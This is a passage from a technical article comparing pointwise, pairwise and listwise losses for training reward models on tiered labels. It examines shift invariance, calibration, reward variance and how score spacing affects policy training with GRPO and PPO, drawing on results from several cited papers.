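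$$L=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(\hat R_i-t_i\big)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of tiers, $t_i$ is the tier number counted from 0, and $\hat R_i$ is the predicted rank, smoothed so that training can adjust it gradually. With exact ranks and three tiers, the correct order has a loss of 0, and swapping the top two recordings gives a loss of 2/3. Unlike the tiered contrastive loss, this loss stops pushing scores apart once the order is right and the gaps are wide enough for the smoothed ranks to be accurate.

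The pointwise baseline was a classification loss from earlier work. It divides the range of predicted rewards into fixed bands, one per tier, and pulls every recording toward the middle of its band. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can exclude the rater's true reward function, because recordings in the same tier may differ in quality. R4's loss avoids this problem. If the labels contain no errors and the ranks are exact, its loss is zero for precisely those reward functions that put every recording above all those from lower tiers. A simple count of misordered pairs would have the same property, so the proof supports using comparisons instead of fixed bands, but not lists instead of pairs.

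In three simulated tasks with a fixed, balanced set of ratings, the robots either learned significantly faster or ended with significantly higher rewards when the reward model was trained with R4 (five seeds, $p<0.03$). The training procedure was otherwise the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the loss better than either text study.

Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate 100 recordings in one or both of two tasks, using as many tiers as they liked. The raters used 4 to 12 tiers, and some put only one recording in a tier. R4 again did better in both tasks ($p<0.006$). Part of this advantage may come from sampling one recording per tier, which gives rare tiers more weight than an ordinary average over all the ratings would.

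In six further tasks, the robots received new ratings as they learned. In four of them, R4 reached significantly higher final rewards than all its rivals, including three methods that learn from pairwise preferences. But R4 had its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing recordings. The rivals used their default settings, after R4's schedule made them worse in a trial. Each unit of the feedback budget was a rating for R4 and a comparison for the pairwise methods, so the experiment compared kinds of feedback as well as losses. None of the experiments trained a pairwise loss on the tier labels that R4 used.

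*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) compares pointwise and pairwise losses for models that score individual steps of reasoning. The same model was fine-tuned on identical sets of correct and incorrect steps, once with each kind of loss, and the pairwise version accepted fewer incorrect steps. These labels had only two tiers, and the number of incorrect steps accepted also depends on the score cutoff, which a pairwise loss doesn't determine.

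In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found an advantage for squared error. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on pairs of rated answers from HelpSteer2, using five seeds and the same number of tuning trials for each of the two main losses. Each model then selected the 30% of answers it scored highest from a pool covering many prompts. At the larger size, the answers selected by the squared-error models had human ratings averaging 0.18 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by the Bradley-Terry models. The test's design favors squared error, because Bradley-Terry doesn't train scores to be comparable across prompts. Still, the result shows that squared error doesn't have to fail in the way that Bailleux and colleagues observed.

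In the same study, a third loss kept only the part of the squared error that concerns differences between answers to the same prompt:

$$L_W=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i<j}(e_i-e_j)^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the score of answer $i$ minus its rating, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors over the prompt's $n$ answers. This is a pairwise loss because each term on the right-hand side depends on two answers. Unlike Bradley-Terry, it uses the size of the rating gap.

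Dropping the prompt's average rating lowered the larger model's accuracy from 68.1% to 65.0% on HelpSteer2, which has two answers per prompt. On the older HelpSteer dataset, which has four answers per prompt, it raised that model's accuracy from 75.3% to 76.1%, and the smaller model also gained 0.8 points.

A theoretical result in *Pointwise or Pairwise* offers a possible explanation. It assumes that each rating consists of a part the model can learn and an offset that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Training on differences cancels the offset, which removes a source of bias. For linear models, however, it can also make the estimates less precise, because answers to the same prompt may differ too little in the features the model learns from. Neither loss is therefore always better. This explanation fits the two datasets, since average ratings vary considerably between prompts in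 HelpSteer and hardly at all in HelpSteer2. Canceling the offset would help on HelpSteer but only discard information on HelpSteer2. The datasets also differ in the number of answers per prompt, which could also have contributed to the results.

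## Do tier labels mean the same thing for every prompt?

An average answer to the Moon question leaves out the cause. A judge might also call a proof of a hard theorem average when it has a gap, because complete proofs are rare. If both labels mean the same quality, a reward model should give the two answers similar scores, and a loss that only compares answers to the same prompt discards useful information. But if the judge's standard changes from prompt to prompt, a pointwise loss trains the model to reproduce those changes.

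A prompt's average label mixes the real quality of its answers with the strictness of the judge. If every answer to a prompt is in tier B, the policy may be unable to handle the prompt, or the judge may have been harsh. Pointwise losses keep both kinds of variation, while relative losses discard both. Having several people label the same answers would show whether one of them is stricter than the rest. Detecting a change of standard that they all share from one prompt to another would require comparisons between answers to different prompts, like the ones Sun and colleagues simulated.

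A relative loss discards a smaller share of the label information when each prompt has more answers. Subtracting the average from a prompt's $n$ labels leaves $n-1$ independent numbers, so the loss discards half of the information with two answers per prompt, a quarter with four and a sixth with six.

A labeling standard that varies between prompts does less harm to a pointwise model if the variation is predictable from the prompt. If a judge is harsh on all legal questions, the model learns to score legal answers lower, and GRPO removes the difference when it subtracts the group average. If strictness varies unpredictably, for example because prompts are randomly assigned to annotators who differ in strictness, it adds noise to the targets.

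### The same answers, rated and compared

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024) was the first paper to compare the two approaches on matched data. For each prompt, usually three to five annotators rated two answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, then recorded which answer was better and by how much. The gap between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when those ratings were equal, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs.

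This shows that a five-point scale hides differences between answers, and three tiers would probably hide more. It doesn't show whether a 3 means the same for every prompt. The figure may exaggerate the hidden differences, because annotators had to pick a winner unless both answers were invalid, and the guidelines told them to break ties by choosing the shorter answer. They also saw both answers while rating them, so the ratings may partly reflect how the two compared.

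The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each kind of label. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

| Loss | Started from the language model | Started from the helpfulness regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry differ by 0.3 points, or about nine of the benchmark's 2,985 items if all items count equally, which is too small a gap to show which is better. The researchers tried three learning rates per model, tested several checkpoints on RewardBench itself and reported the best score. When they retrained the 93.7 model without 42 prompts that partly matched RewardBench prompts, it scored 93.3, a larger change than the gap between the two losses. The experiment therefore suggests that the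 approaches were about equal at this size, provided that the pairwise loss used the strength of the preference.

The improvement to 93.7 appears to come from the separately collected preferences rather than from pairwise training itself. In one control experiment, the researchers started from the same regression model (93.0), turned the original ratings into pairs, and trained on those with the scaled loss. The resulting model scored 92.9. Training a policy by DPO showed a similar difference. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy scored 52.8 with collected preferences and 47.7 with converted ratings. A developer who has only tier labels shouldn't expect the same gain from converting them into pairs.

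RewardBench can't settle whether ratings mean the same for every prompt, since each item compares answers to one prompt.

### A later comparison on the same data

Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with smaller models. Regression scored higher than Bradley-Terry for 37 of their 40 language models, and the average gap across all 40 was about 13 points. They suggest that the gap shrinks as models get stronger and might disappear at 70 billion parameters. Their results give this little support, since the gap was 15.8 points for Gemma 2 9B, their best regression model, and 28.2 for Falcon3 10B, the largest model they trained.

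They also acknowledge that their Bradley-Terry training was unstable and prone to overfitting, so part of the 13-point gap may reflect the training recipe. Regression still has a practical advantage, since it worked across many models without special care.

### Two prompts with the same loss

Suppose a reward model gives scores of 3, 1 and −1 to S, A and B answers to the Moon question, and 13, 11 and 9 to S, A and B answers to a question about boiling an egg. Both sets of scores are in the right order with the same gaps, but the B answer about the egg scores 6 points higher than the S answer about the Moon.

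Under Plackett-Luce, the probability that the S answer to the egg question comes first is

$$\frac{e^{13}}{e^{13}+e^{11}+e^{9}}=\frac{e^{10}\,e^{3}}{e^{10}\,(e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{-1})}=\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{-1}}\approx 0.867$$

The factor $e^{10}$ cancels, leaving the same probability as for the Moon question. It also cancels in every later step of the ranking, so both lists have a loss of 0.27. The tiered contrastive loss, ListNet and a sum of Bradley-Terry terms also each give the two lists equal losses. Squared error with targets of 3, 2 and 1 gives different losses, totaling 5 for the Moon question and 245 for the egg question.

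Rankings determine a reward only up to an added constant, as Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) correctly state in *Steered Not Stirred*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is therefore wrong to list an "absolute reward scale" among the things that listwise models learn and pairwise models don't, since the loss it prints below that claim is Plackett-Luce, which is fitted to rankings. If "scale" means the size of the gaps between rewards, Plackett-Luce does constrain it, but so does the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss.

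For a shift-invariant loss, the gradients with respect to a prompt's scores add up to zero. In the earlier example with one answer per tier, the tiered loss had gradients of −0.551, +0.036 and +0.515. Such a loss has no direct effect on a prompt's average score, which depends instead on where the network started and on the side effects of training on other prompts.

The side effects can be large. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* started from the regression model, whose scores were typically between 0 and 4. After Bradley-Terry training and a final step that extrapolated the change in its weights, its scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the chosen one as the rejected one.

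### When the level matters

Many uses of a reward model don't depend on the level. Best-of-N sampling compares answers to one prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group average. There is also a more general argument. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model $p$. The ideal policy is then

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

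where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. Sargood and colleagues study how to steer generative models toward distributions of this form. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the ideal policy stays the same.

PPO can reach that policy only if its value function learns each prompt's reward level. Until then, the 10-point difference between the Moon and egg questions outweighs the 2-point gaps between tiers, and the policy gets large positive or negative advantages that have little to do with the quality of its answers.

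A fixed threshold, like the gates in RecGPT-V2, depends entirely on the score's absolute level. With a cutoff of 5, a system would accept the false egg answer and reject the best Moon answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* therefore recommends regression models for filtering training data by absolute score, and Bradley-Terry models only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten answers to a prompt.

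### What a bound fixes

A sigmoid on the output breaks shift invariance. Suppose the network's raw outputs for two answers are 1 and −1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 3 to both raw outputs changes the scores to 0.98 and 0.88. The gap falls from 0.46 to 0.10, and the Bradley-Terry loss rises from 0.49 to 0.64. The sigmoid also keeps every score between 0 and 1, so drift as large as that in the egg example is impossible.

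Even when scores are bounded between 0 and 1, a tier can mean different things for different prompts. If a prompt's answers fall into only two tiers, the pairwise and tiered losses push the higher tier toward 1 and the lower toward 0. An A answer is therefore pushed toward 0 if the other tier is S, but toward 1 if it is B. The loss doesn't resolve this conflict, though a trained network will partly smooth it out because it has to score similar answers alike.

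*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers a related case in robotics, where a tanh function keeps rewards between 0 and a maximum. It compares reward models trained on the same kind of ranked lists with a listwise Plackett-Luce loss and with a pairwise loss. With 500 units of feedback, the average success rate over eight robot tasks was 67% with the listwise loss and 75% with the pairwise loss. Results varied widely between runs, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, but it gives no sign that a bounded score favors listwise training.

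Another partial fix is to center the rewards. TRL, a widely used training library, can add a penalty to the reward model's loss when the average score differs from zero. For one pair, such a penalty can take the form

$$\lambda\,(r_c+r_r)^2$$

Centering stops the reward level from drifting, but it pulls every pair toward the same average. An A answer gets a negative target when paired with an S answer and a positive one when paired with a B answer. Centering assumes that the answers to every prompt are equally good on average, whereas the model could have learned from absolute labels how that average differs between prompts.

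### Calibration within a prompt

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging reward models by calibration as well as accuracy and effect on the policy, because their raw scores aren't absolute measurements.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the Ties subset, which kept five categories of prompts with one correct answer among four. From the four scores they computed the probability that each answer is the best. They then sorted all these probabilities into ten bins of equal width and calculated the expected calibration error,

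$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ is their average probability and $\text{freq}_b$ is the share of those answers that were correct.

Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers. It was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because one small error can make such an answer wrong.

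This measure is sensitive to the size of the score gaps. With scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, a softmax gives the first answer a probability of 0.71. Doubling the scores raises it to 0.95 without changing which answer the model picks. A developer can therefore correct some miscalibration after training by dividing all scores by a constant. (The paper's appendix divides each reward by the sum of the four rewards. That works only if "reward" there means the exponential of the score, since Bradley-Terry scores can be negative.)

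However, the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores does not change the probabilities, so a reward model could have zero calibration error and still score a bad answer to one prompt higher than an excellent answer to another. Calibration in this sense does not show that a fixed threshold will work across prompts.

There is also no good evidence for the suggestion in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that listwise training improves calibration. In a separate experiment, Thies and colleagues trained small models to predict people's rankings of films and political parties. Models trained with the Plackett-Luce loss were generally poorly calibrated, and a method that learned each pair separately did best on pairs. But the pairwise method used decision trees with an extra calibration step, while the Plackett-Luce model was a neural network, so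 the loss wasn't the only difference.

### Adding an absolute anchor

Search and advertising companies met this problem before reward models did. An ad auction multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the advertiser's bid, so a model that only puts the ads in the right order isn't enough. Yan and colleagues proposed a loss with two parts in 2022, one for the ranking and one that encourages calibration. For tier labels, a loss of this kind could be

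$$L=L_{\text{rank}}+\lambda\sum_i (r_i-t_i)^2$$

where $L_{\text{rank}}$ is any shift-invariant loss. Its gradients add up to zero over a prompt, so at the optimum the regression errors must add up to zero as well. The average score for each prompt then equals its average label, however small $\lambda$ is.

The ranking part of the loss still widens the gaps between individual scores. For example, one prompt might have an S and an A answer and another an A and a B answer, with S, A and B numbered 3, 2 and 1 as usual. With Bradley-Terry as the ranking part, the optimal scores for the two A answers are as follows.

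| $\lambda$ | A answer next to S | A answer next to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 2.01 |

A small $\lambda$ sets the overall level of a prompt's scores but does not make a tier mean the same thing across prompts. ListNet does not conflict with squared error when labels are certain, because its optimum already places neighbouring tiers one point apart. Squared error then only determines the constant added to all of the prompt's scores, and both A answers score 2 for any positive $\lambda$. When labels are uncertain, the two losses disagree slightly, as in the earlier example where their optimal gaps were 0.57 and 0.60.

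Bai and colleagues removed a similar conflict for yes-or-no labels in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2023). Logistic regression makes $\sigma(r_i)$ the probability that item $i$ is relevant, whereas a softmax loss makes $e^{r_i}$ proportional to it, and the same scores generally can't do both. They replaced the exponentials in the listwise part:

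$$-\sum_i y_i\log\frac{\sigma(r_i)}{\sum_j\sigma(r_j)}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a relevant item and 0 otherwise. Scores that give the right probabilities now also minimize the ranking part.

Reward models have used looser versions of this idea. *HelpSteer2-Preference* applied the two losses in sequence, and the second stage erased the scale set by the first. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains with both losses at once, but with separate outputs on a shared network, so the ratings don't directly fix the level of the comparison score. Chen and colleagues' OPRM comes closer, because its tier regions constrain the same ratings it compares.

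An artificial answer with a fixed score, like Rho and Lee's outside option, is a different kind of anchor. (ResponseRank also has an artificial item with a value of 0, but ranks it against score differences, which stay the same when all of a prompt's scores shift together.) For tier labels, a developer could give the artificial answer a score of 0 and place it between A and B for every prompt. In the tiered contrastive loss, the Moon list would then have a loss of 0.91 and the egg list 9.27, because the bad egg answer scores far above 0. Prompts with only B answers would also contribute to training, because those answers should score below 0.

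One anchor still doesn't distinguish a prompt with only S answers from one with only A answers, so a second anchor is needed between A and S. The probability that an answer beats an anchor at $\zeta$ is $\sigma(r-\zeta)$, which is the threshold probability in ordinal regression. Adding enough anchors to give every tier a fixed meaning therefore amounts to adding WildReward's pointwise loss to the listwise loss.

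## Does wider separation train a better policy?

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* credits its listwise reward model with "more discriminative optimization signals", and Bailleux and colleagues attribute the failure of squared error to compressed scores. Claims like these can refer to the order of the scores, their relative spacing or their overall scale, and different uses of the scores depend on different properties. Suppose an S, an A and a B answer score 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 3, 1 and 2 would change the order. Scores of 3, 2.9 and 1 would keep the order but change the relative spacing. Scores of 30, 20 and 10 would change only the overall scale.

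| Use of the scores | Order | Spacing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | Matters | No effect | No effect |
| Reinforcement learning on ranks | Matters | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation | Matters | Matters | No effect |
| GRPO, without the division | Matters | Matters | Matters |

### Accurate but slow

The main theoretical argument for wide separation comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the answers that a particular policy $\pi$ writes to a prompt:

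$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance of a reward model's scores under a policy is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently from that policy. Ranking accuracy depends only on the signs of these gaps, so a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still have a variance close to zero.

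Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, with the variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. When the policy's likely answers all score about the same, their advantages are close to zero, and so is the gradient. The higher derivatives are also small, so training can't start slowly and then accelerate rapidly.

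They also prove that a reward model that orders every pair correctly can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while one that gets almost every pair wrong improves it quickly. The inaccurate model succeeds because it scores one very good answer far above all the others.

The proofs assume very small learning steps and exact gradients, but real training estimates gradients from a sample of answers. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every possible answer, so what it learns about one answer doesn't generalize to similar ones.

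Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If S, A and B answers score 1, 0.5 and 0, a policy that writes them 20%, 60% and 20% of the time has a reward variance of 0.10. Once the policy improves to 90% S and 10% A, the variance falls to 0.0225. Tier labels don't directly train a reward model to separate one S answer from another, so the training signal fades as the policy improves.

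Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models with the same Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of training prompts whose answers came from the policy rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model kept the order of the true reward but compressed the gaps between scores. All scores were on a common scale.

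| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy.

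These correlations come from only six reward models. Among the five trained ones, higher variance always came with higher accuracy on the policy's own answers, so only the artificially compressed model helps distinguish between the two explanations. The experiment also shows that changing the training answers can double the reward variance under the same loss function, but it doesn't compare different loss functions.

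Multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance too, but when Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, it didn't change the trends. They point out that noise may dominate the estimated gradient when the variance is low, and that scaling up the scores amplifies the noise as well. They suggest training reward models with larger margins, but didn't test this.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the rewards before each GRPO update to raise their variance, and cites the theorem as a guarantee of faster training. But the theorem only gives a minimum training time, so raising the variance removes one obstacle to fast training without guaranteeing it.

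### When the scale cancels

Standard GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, which removes the overall scale. The table shows how much difference this makes in Bailleux and colleagues' example about the man playing guitar, treating its five explanations as one GRPO group.

| Explanation | Squared error: score | Squared error: advantage | ListNet: score | ListNet: advantage |
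|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.42 |
| Good | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Poor | 0.49 | −0.69 | 0.32 | −0.72 |
| Nonsense | 0.48 | −1.54 | 0.13 | −1.41 |

The raw gap between gold and nonsense is 26 times as wide with ListNet. After the division it is only 10% wider, and the two columns of advantages have a correlation of 0.97. The compressed scores mainly lose the distinction between gold and good. Some of this loss may be due to rounding, since the published scores have only two decimals.

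Division also magnifies noise. If irrelevant details of wording move each score by about 0.01, the advantage changes by 0.86 for the squared-error model, which is as large as the step from one tier to the next, and by 0.04 for the ListNet model. Compression therefore does harm only when it shrinks the gaps between tiers more than the noise within them. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, division magnifies noise whichever reward model scored them.

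Bailleux and colleagues' separation ratio doesn't distinguish these cases, because random scores with the right spread would have a perfect ratio of 1. Reward variance has the same limitation. A separate test of order is more informative: of 2,000 pairs of held-out explanations, the ListNet model ranked 87% in the intended order, the RankNet model 76% and the squared-error model 62%. The squared-error model ordered explanations less accurately as well as compressing their scores, so scale alone can't explain its policy's failure.

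### When the scale matters

If training only subtracts a baseline, the squared-error scores give advantages between −0.018 and 0.012, while the ListNet scores give advantages between −0.39 and 0.39. As in reward model training, a higher learning rate or an optimizer such as Adam can largely make up for this. The penalty for moving away from the original policy is harder to get around, because it has a scale of its own. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds between two answers by

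$$e^{(r_i-r_j)/\lambda}$$

Bailleux and colleagues set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to 0.1. At that setting, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the gold explanation over the nonsense one by about 2,400 with the ListNet scores, but by only 1.35 with the squared-error scores. Even a perfectly optimized policy would therefore have learned little from the squared-error scores. They call their PPO advantage "normalized", but the formula they print only subtracts the value function's estimate. If that is how training worked, the penalty may explain the failure better than noisy advantages do. Multiplying the squared-error scores by 26 or lowering $\lambda$ to about 0.004 would also restore the effect of the gold–nonsense gap, without a new loss.

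RecGPT-V2 also leaves out the division, and the sigmoid on its reward model keeps any gap between scores below 1. The reward for its recommendation lines has another fixed point, because a line that is too similar to recent ones gets zero, however good it is. Suppose a group has four lines. Three pass this diversity test, one from each tier, and the fourth fails it. For the three that pass, the table uses the gold, fair and nonsense scores from the guitar example.

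| Line | Compressed: reward | Compressed: advantage | Separated: reward | Separated: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.26 |
| Fails the diversity test | 0 | −0.37 | 0 | −0.39 |

With compressed scores, the bad line gets a positive advantage just for being different, and the policy learns almost nothing about quality. Dividing by the standard deviation wouldn't help, because it would scale all four advantages by the same factor. Wide separation helps whenever a reward model's score is weighed against another reward or rule on a fixed scale.

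For product predictions, the reward model only passes or fails each list of predictions, so wider gaps can help only by moving more lists to the correct side of the threshold.

### Where the middle tier should sit

A follow-up from the same Princeton group complicates the case for high variance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study which answers gain probability during training. In their simplest case, a softmax turns a separate logit for each answer into the policy's probabilities, and the logit of answer $y$ changes at the rate

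$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare answer that is much better.

Suppose a policy can give only three answers, and it gives the S answer 10% of the time, the A answer 60% and the B answer 30%. If S scores 1 and B scores 0, the effect of training depends on the score of A.

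| Score of A | Reward variance | Change in S logit | Change in A logit | Change in B logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.193 | +0.033 | +0.168 | −0.201 |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | +0.060 | +0.060 | −0.120 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | +0.084 | −0.036 | −0.048 |

All three reward models rank the answers perfectly. The one with the highest variance pushes the policy mainly toward the average answer. If the true values are 1, 0.5 and 0, it also raises quality fastest at first, because it moves probability away from the bad answer. Later, when nearly every answer is average, the S answer's reward is only 0.05 above the mean, so its probability grows very slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can get stuck near mediocre answers in this way for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring mediocre answers too low can therefore help, if the policy is more likely to write them than the best ones.

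This is a problem for the tiered contrastive loss with bounded scores. As calculated earlier, its optimum with four answers per tier puts A at 0.95, while squared error with evenly spaced targets puts it at 0.5. Spacing can therefore favor the pointwise loss even when the listwise loss produces a larger reward variance.

The proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy, but Shang and colleagues also ran experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They designed versions of ranking accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it should harm training. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. They also found that giving credit for partly correct answers can hurt training if the policy starts out much more likely to produce them than fully correct answers.

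### Ranks in place of scores

One way to find out whether spacing helps is to remove it. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, replace the reward of the answer ranked $k$-th out of $G$ with

$$\frac{G-k}{G-1}$$

so that the best answer gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the rest are evenly spaced. They argue that Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit and that one extreme score can distort a whole group, as in the earlier example where raising the top reward from 3 to 9 taught the policy to avoid the middle answer. With ranks, the middle answer's advantage would have stayed at zero. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the top answer really was so much better than the others.

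Niu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing tasks. They used two published reward models, each with its original scores and with ranks.

| Reward model | Original scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM (8 billion parameters) | 73.12 | 74.71 |

The policies got slightly better when equal steps replaced the original spacing of the scores. If that spacing had carried much useful information, they should have got worse. The paper shows no repeated runs for these results, so the gains could be partly chance, but they don't support the idea that wider or more detailed gaps train a better policy.

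The paper's own ranking model scored 81.33 on the same benchmark. It takes several answers together as input and outputs their order, so it isn't a reward model in the sense used here. Its training data also differed, and some of the labels came from a stronger language model. Its lead therefore doesn't isolate the effect of listwise training.

In their mathematics experiments, GRPO with correctness as the only reward averaged 36.3% on four benchmarks, and adding the ranking model raised this to 38.0%. As a control, they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones but otherwise ordered them at random, and the average was 37.5%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came without any information about which correct answers were better.

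*GOPO* (2026) also replaces GRPO's standardized rewards with ranks. By step 100 it had matched GRPO's final validation reward, and its policy at that step won 52% of comparisons with GRPO's final policy. This suggests that GOPO reaches about the same quality faster.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, get their rewards directly from an AI judge that compares every pair of answers in a group. They discard comparisons that contradict the best overall order they can find, then score each answer by its wins minus its losses. Four answers in a fully consistent order always get 3, 1, −1 and −3, whatever the differences in quality, so after standardization these rewards are the same as ranks. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained this way scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, against 51.6 with an ordinary pairwise reward, 49.4 with a listwise one and 48.4 with a pointwise one,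 each with a margin of error of about one point. "Pairwise", "listwise" and "pointwise" here describe how Liu and colleagues queried the judge, so we can't use these results to rank the three kinds of training loss. They show that a reward with almost no information about the size of quality differences can work well.

Rank-based rewards still magnify noise, because four nearly identical answers get the same rewards as four very different ones.

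### Wide gaps on wrong judgements

A wide gap strengthens the reward model's mistakes as much as its correct judgements. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, wrongly scoring a bad answer 0.03 above a good one multiplies the odds of the bad answer by 1.35 in the ideal policy, and a mistaken gap of 0.3 multiplies them by 20.

Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four published reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the policies trained with it didn't have the highest true reward.

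The damage from a mistake also depends on how likely the policy is to write the overrated answer. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on answers that are very unlikely at the start of training have little effect for a limited time. The longer the training, the lower that starting probability must be for the guarantee to hold, and it shrinks exponentially with training time.

In the longer runs of Razin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on imperfect reward models improved quickly at first, but their true reward leveled off sooner than when policies were trained on the true reward itself. In some cases it could fall as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. Wide separation is therefore most useful in short training runs, while accuracy becomes more important the longer a developer optimizes against the same reward model.
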